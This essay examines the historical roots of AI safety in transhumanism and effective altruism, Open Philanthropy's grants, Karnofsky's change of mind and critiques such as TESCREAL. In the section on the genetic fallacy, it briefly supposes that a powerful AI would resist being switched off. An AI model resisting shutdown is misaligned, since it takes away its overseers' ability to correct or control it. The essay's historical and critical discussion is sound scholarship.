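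This describes Bostrom's proposals for the years before superintelligence better than it describes what might follow. A singleton that could enforce treaties on every state would end the independence of states, about as large a change as international politics allows. In 2019 Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance and much stronger global government as protection against technologies that would let small groups destroy civilisation. Bell and Taillandier discuss these ideas and acknowledge that they suggest a return to world government. Their conclusion is more convincing about economics, since Bostrom gave little attention to alternatives to capitalism.

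Bostrom's singleton also raises the question of who would be in charge. He hoped it would serve "all the parties that have a say in its construction", which offers little to anyone without a say. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence* he wrote that such a machine should be built only for the benefit of all humanity, but he described no political process that would hold its builders to this. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained of "AI vanguardism", in which a small group of experts, and then their machine, would decide for everybody else.

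### Older fears of extinction

People feared human extinction before Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about it. In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces the idea to the Enlightenment. Earlier believers in an apocalypse expected God to bring history to a meaningful end. Many who doubted this still assumed that nature would always produce minds somewhere. After naturalists showed that whole species disappear and astronomers began to think of the universe as indifferent, people could imagine an end that served no purpose. In 1826, Mary Shelley published a novel about the last man alive.

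The early transhumanists inherited this. Haldane warned that humanity might go "the way of the dodo and the kiwi". In his story "The Last Judgment" (1927), people make the Earth unsafe by searching for new sources of energy. Most remain complacent, but a small minority leaves for Venus. These warnings make it hard to argue that transhumanism was optimistic until Bostrom changed it. Haldane, like Bostrom later, saw the danger as a reason to take control of human evolution.

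Drexler is harder to fit into a simple story of hope turning into fear, because he belonged to the Extropians' own circle. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) promised cheap goods, long life and space settlement. It also warned that self-copying machines might spread out of control and destroy living things, or give a state overwhelming military power. Drexler did not think a ban would work, since other countries would carry on, and he hoped that democracies would stay ahead and develop defences. In a note, Bell and Taillandier call the book an important forerunner that Bostrom acknowledged.

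The change was therefore narrower than the chapter's title suggests. Drexler had already described a dangerous technology and a race to control it, and Yudkowsky's 1999 plan already treated extinction as the only failure that mattered. Over the next few years, Yudkowsky stopped treating AI as a remedy and began treating it as a danger, and Bostrom gave philosophers a definition of existential risk and a calculation that put safety before speed. Both kept the goal of a posthuman future, whose value made the calculation favor safety so heavily.

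### Four Extropians in 2026

In January 2026, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met online to debate AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the edited video, and its writer admits to being firmly pro-AI. That may have affected what the article emphasizes, but the disagreement it describes is too wide to be a matter of tone.

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted his supporters to evade regulators. He later argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone will die, because nobody understands how current systems work inside. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would call the outcome a success if humanity survived, even if it took a conventional war.

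More replied with the danger of not building advanced AI. Everyone now alive is dying of old age, he said, and AI could help. Bostrom had allowed in 2003 for the view that delay does great harm because existing people die in the meantime. More and Yudkowsky could therefore disagree about what to do even if they agreed on the probabilities, which they plainly don't. Other speakers preferred several imperfect layers of protection to Yudkowsky's demand for certainty, and they preferred defences such as vaccines to worldwide control. Some suggested improving human brains to keep up with the machines, but Yudkowsky doubted this would work.

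Mindplex also records that Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he himself might have invented the paperclip machine that Bostrom made famous.

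## What interviews and grants show about effective altruism and AI safety

In early 2011 the Singularity Institute was still small, spending about $500,000 a year. It had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the technology investor Peter Thiel. Its staff gave these rough figures to Holden Karnofsky, who had worked in hedge funds before co-founding the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna.

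Karnofsky's decisions are central to the AI safety case in the 2025 paper by Taillandier and colleagues. He published notes from his conversations and a long explanation of why he changed his mind, so readers can check this part of the history more closely than they can anonymous interviews.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky met people from the institute's circle in 2007. He wrote on the blog of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In notes of the interview the following February, Karnofsky (2011) accepted that an AI with harmful goals was an existential risk, and that a friendly one built first would be "astronomically beneficial". He doubted that the institute's team would help to build it. The team had no patents or commercial products, and the people who seemed best placed to judge its arguments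 mostly ignored them.

The institute was not yet asking for a grant at the time of the interview, although the paper presents the interview as Karnofsky's explanation of why he would not recommend one. The institute's staff had no immediate plans for more money, and Karnofsky was mainly wondering what to tell people who already donated. He also rejected an argument he had heard from some supporters, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation because so much was at stake. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for a vast but very improbable reward. The institute's staff said they rejected the argument too.

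In May 2011 Karnofsky spoke to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. In the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn says the institute's most important contribution was to point out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique, arguing that even a machine designed to be friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. He also distinguished tools, such as route planners, which work out an answer and leave people to act on it, from agents, which act by themselves to reach a goal. He thought the institute had given no good reason to expect agents. He guessed that computer scientists had this objection or a better one in mind but had not bothered to write it down.

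Karnofsky described what happened next in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he learned that many AI researchers had no particular objection to the institute's arguments but were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. In February 2014 staff of GiveWell (2014) interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of praise, Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had assumed did not exist. He concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks, and that nobody had clearly thought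 about them more than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

This reasoning can justify taking a question seriously, but it gives only weak support to any particular answer, because people who have never studied a problem seldom have a good objection ready. Taillandier and colleagues say that effective altruists relied mainly on "entrepreneurial intuition" to judge how urgent AI safety was. This fits Karnofsky's comparison of his role to an investor's, but it leaves out his technical reasons. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful actions, had persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools. Deep learning also made it harder to see how a system reached its answers. Later research could test both claims.

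The paper dates the reversal to 2015. Karnofsky had accepted the risk as real by early that year, and Open Philanthropy then helped fund a call for research proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such dangers. Open Philanthropy did not make the cause a priority until May 2016, when Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would become "a major priority in 2016".

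### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists often compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how little others are doing about it, and how much extra money or work would help. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky wrote that AI risk had "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability". Karnofsky considered it important because AI might change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had. Neglectedness was less certain, because the attention that had convinced Karnofsky might have convinced other donors too, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for a survey of the field before committing itself.

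Tractability was the weakest of the three ratings, and Taillandier and colleagues argue that the main justification for funding AI safety was instead its potential "high reward". Suppose, as an invented example, that one programme is certain to save 1,000 lives, and a research grant of the same size has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing 8 billion deaths. The expected value of the research is 8 billion divided by 10,000, or 800,000 lives. At one chance in a million it is 8,000 lives, still more than the programme saves, but at one in a billion it is only eight. Nobody can measure the real chance. Counting future people, as Bostrom did, makes the possible benefit so large that the research has the higher expected value at almost any probability.

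Karnofsky's own explanation relies less on such enormous numbers than the paper suggests. He continued to reject arguments based on extremely small probabilities, and he came to respect staff at the institute and at FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, partly because they did not rely on such arguments. They generally expected to show that the scenarios they feared had a probability of at least 1 or 10 per cent. The interviews are better evidence that concern for future people played a role. One FHI fellow explained that including "astronomical" amounts of future welfare had made treatments for malaria and worms look less effective by comparison.

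AI safety differed from the paper's other two cases, tropical diseases and meat grown from animal cells, because its donors were trying to create the expertise they would need to judge their own grants. For tropical diseases, effective altruists mostly paid to distribute known treatments, and they seldom worked with the scientists who studied the diseases. They could also check their estimates against trials. In 2012 Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate, lowered its estimate for deworming after significant errors came to light in the figures behind it. Meat grown from animal cells was more speculative, though researchers could at least produce a burger and taste it. One charity evaluator thought the meat might take 10 to 70 years to become competitive, and called its own calculation of the cost-effectiveness of a charity in the field too speculative.

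### The grant figures

According to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research from 2016 to 2023. They list $30 million for OpenAI, $211 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell led, and $14 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The Berkeley figure is far too high. The three amounts total $255 million, which would leave only about $15 million for all other recipients over eight years.

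The funders' records list three direct grants to the centre. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) lists $5,555,550 for its launch. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists $200,000 for student and postdoctoral research. The largest grant, in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021), was $11,955,246 over five years, an amount the funder updated in April 2024. The three grants total $17,710,796, about a twelfth of what the paper reports. A stray digit may explain the paper's error, since $11 million would be close to the 2021 grant alone.

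Some money also reached the centre through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy gave the initiative $705,000, partly for machine learning researchers, as well as $1,126,160 towards computing and $500,000 for interns. These grants bring the total to about $20 million. The initiative had also received grants in July 2017 and January 2019, but those would have to total about $190 million for the published figure to be correct.

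The correction strengthens the paper's point that the funder supported transhumanist organisations as well as universities. If Berkeley had received $211 million, a university centre would have received about 15 times as much as MIRI, which the paper calls a transhumanist organisation. The direct grants to Berkeley were actually only about a quarter larger than MIRI's $14 million. But if the $270 million total is right, more than three-quarters of the money went to recipients that the paper does not name, so the three it names are not enough to judge how transhumanist the funding was as a whole.

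### What people in the field said

Several interviewees described AI safety as a moral choice that went against their professional interests. The student won over by population ethics at first thought the arguments conflicted with what he knew about machine learning. A computer science professor said that "maybe if I were a better person" he would spend more time on the subject, but he feared losing his funding and being unable to support his students. These accounts explain why somebody might enter an unfashionable field, but they are a poor guide to people who joined after it became well funded.

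Taillandier and colleagues also found disagreement between the movement's leaders and its members. A researcher at Open Philanthropy saw "a little bit of a disconnect" over the leaders' growing interest in existential risk. One donor to malaria charities granted that these charities did not have the highest expected value, but thought the very large numbers used to support the alternatives were "kind of like magic numbers". The FHI fellow who explained the effect of future welfare hoped that longtermism was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

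The most direct statement about transhumanism came from an FHI researcher, who called effective altruism its continuation "in a much wider sense". The paper connects the remark with the ambition to reshape the long-term future. Because the researcher worked under Bostrom, they were well placed to judge how the two movements were related, but also unusually likely to see a connection. "Wider" could mean that effective altruism took transhumanist aims to more people, or that it kept only the broad hope of improving the future. Effective altruists working on other causes, such as raising money for mosquito nets, might have disagreed with both descriptions.

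### Conflict or persuasion?

Taillandier and colleagues attribute the changes in effective altruism's priorities to "struggles between conflicting moral and economic expectations". Some effective altruists wanted safe bets and measurable progress, and others wanted to bet on technological breakthroughs. Taillandier and colleagues reject the account in which the movement came to fund AI safety through a series of logical steps, by extending equal concern for strangers in other countries to animals and then to future generations.

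They are right that philosophy alone did not settle the matter. Peter Singer, whose work inspired much of the movement, had reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, said that longtermism was compatible with any factual view about how best to improve the distant future. A longtermist who thought AI was harmless would therefore have no reason to fund AI safety.

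The evidence that conflict caused the change is weaker. Members disagreed, but few controlled much money. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately given "key individuals (including myself)" great weight in its decisions, and he described slowly changing his own mind. He thought his social circle had influenced him, though only a little. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from FHI. According to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead later investigated the largest grant to the Berkeley centre.

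### The TESCREAL bundle

Other writers see much more unity in this history. In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism into what they call the "TESCREAL" bundle. (Singularitarians want to bring about a beneficial Singularity, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space.) Gebru and Torres treat the seven as overlapping ideologies with roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the bundle motivates much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work. They also say that engineers cannot properly test whether AGI is safe, because it has no defined purpose. In an earlier article, *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* (2023),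 Torres described longtermism as built around a future in which people re-engineer humanity and colonise space.

Several of Taillandier's findings support the idea of a bundle. The same people appear in one movement after another, Bostrom's definition of existential risk assumed that a good future would be posthuman, and Haldane and Huxley supported eugenics. Two other works find similar connections. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report a "strong intellectual entanglement with transhumanism, rationalism, and utilitarianism" among those who fund and study extreme AI risks. They add that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. They cite Taillandier's earlier work, though, so their agreement isn't wholly independent. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes a "techno-utopian complex"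 of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and longtermism, but says the movements are not monolithic.

Her evidence gives less support to the idea of a single ideology. Max More wanted parents to choose their children's genes without government interference, and his politics were very different from Huxley's. The Extropians were libertarians, while most effective altruists placed themselves on the left or centre left in surveys cited by Taillandier and colleagues. Gebru and Torres could answer that people with different politics can share an ideal of improving the human stock. To show that this ideal shaped AI safety, they would need to find it in the reasons people gave for working on AI or spending money on it. It appears in neither Karnofsky's explanation nor the interviews quoted in the paper.

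### A Trojan horse

In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists realised around 2000 that open enthusiasm for new technologies made them look like cranks, so they talked about safety instead, while still wanting the same technologies. Admitting the dangers worked like an inoculation, a small dose of criticism that protected the larger project. Charity for poor countries then got donors used to counting lives, she argues, and the movement could then lead them to future lives and AI. Gleiberman was a doctoral student at Antwerp when she wrote this, and she thanks Taillandier for comments on an earlier version.

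Taillandier has evidence of at least one deliberate strategy. In 2002 the sociologist James Hughes advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. Karnofsky's memories also fit her chronology. The people who told him about AI risk in 2007 were not yet calling themselves effective altruists, and it was not clear to him that altruism was central to their community.

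But Yudkowsky published his design for Friendly AI a year before Hughes gave this advice, and by his own account his fear came from re-examining his earlier plans. He now wants a treaty to stop others from building superintelligence, which would be odd if safety was only a way of promoting superintelligence. The supposed strategy was also slow to work on the movement's largest funder, since Karnofsky resisted the argument for about eight years. He recalled that in his early conversations he took "existential risk" to mean human extinction, and that Bostrom's wider definition "wasn't salient" to him. Gleiberman might reply that a Trojan horse works this way, but we would equally expect this if an idea had spread to people who did not share its inventors' hopes.

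Her argument is stronger when she turns to results. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million as a safety grant, and OpenAI's products later set off a race to build larger models. Gleiberman also points to Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist who co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots and worked at two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Such cases show that safety funding can help build the technology it is meant to make safe, though not that the donors intended this.

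### Where an idea comes from

Defenders of AI safety can reply that this history doesn't show whether the danger is real. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a powerful AI would resist attempts to switch it off, that is true whether a transhumanist or an engineer noticed it first.

Taillandier and her co-authors treat the disputes over priorities as signs of the "contested character" of effective altruism, and explicitly not of a "fundamental epistemological flaw". They object to its politics, and conclude that it helps make existing social and market power a privileged means of social change. That conclusion could be true even if AI were as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes.

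A community's origins still matter when people take its views on trust. After his reversal, Karnofsky decided to give more weight to arguments that attracted attention among effective altruists, because they had recognised early that AI was important. Anyone who does the same is relying on the community's judgement as well as its arguments, and should want to know what its members hoped for and who was missing from it.

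### AI safety since the interviews

Most of Taillandier's interviews took place before 2022, when much of AI safety concerned systems that nobody had built. Researchers can now study models that companies have released and that their own staff use every day. Campos and Schiff note that large language models have led researchers to revise some of the field's concepts. Older concepts that MIRI and FHI promoted are still widely used, including "alignment" and "corrigibility", which means that a system allows people to correct it.

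The social connections continue too. Gleiberman lists Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, among the organisations with money from effective altruist donors. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and the podcast Clearer Thinking describes him as helping to design the company's policy for managing risks from more powerful models.

Effective altruists are still arguing about their priorities. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that some people see effective altruism as a "legacy movement set to fade away" now that AI safety has its own movement, and that others want to return to global health and animal welfare. Its author wants effective altruists to work on more questions about AI, including the welfare of AI systems and the risk that a few people will use AI to concentrate power.
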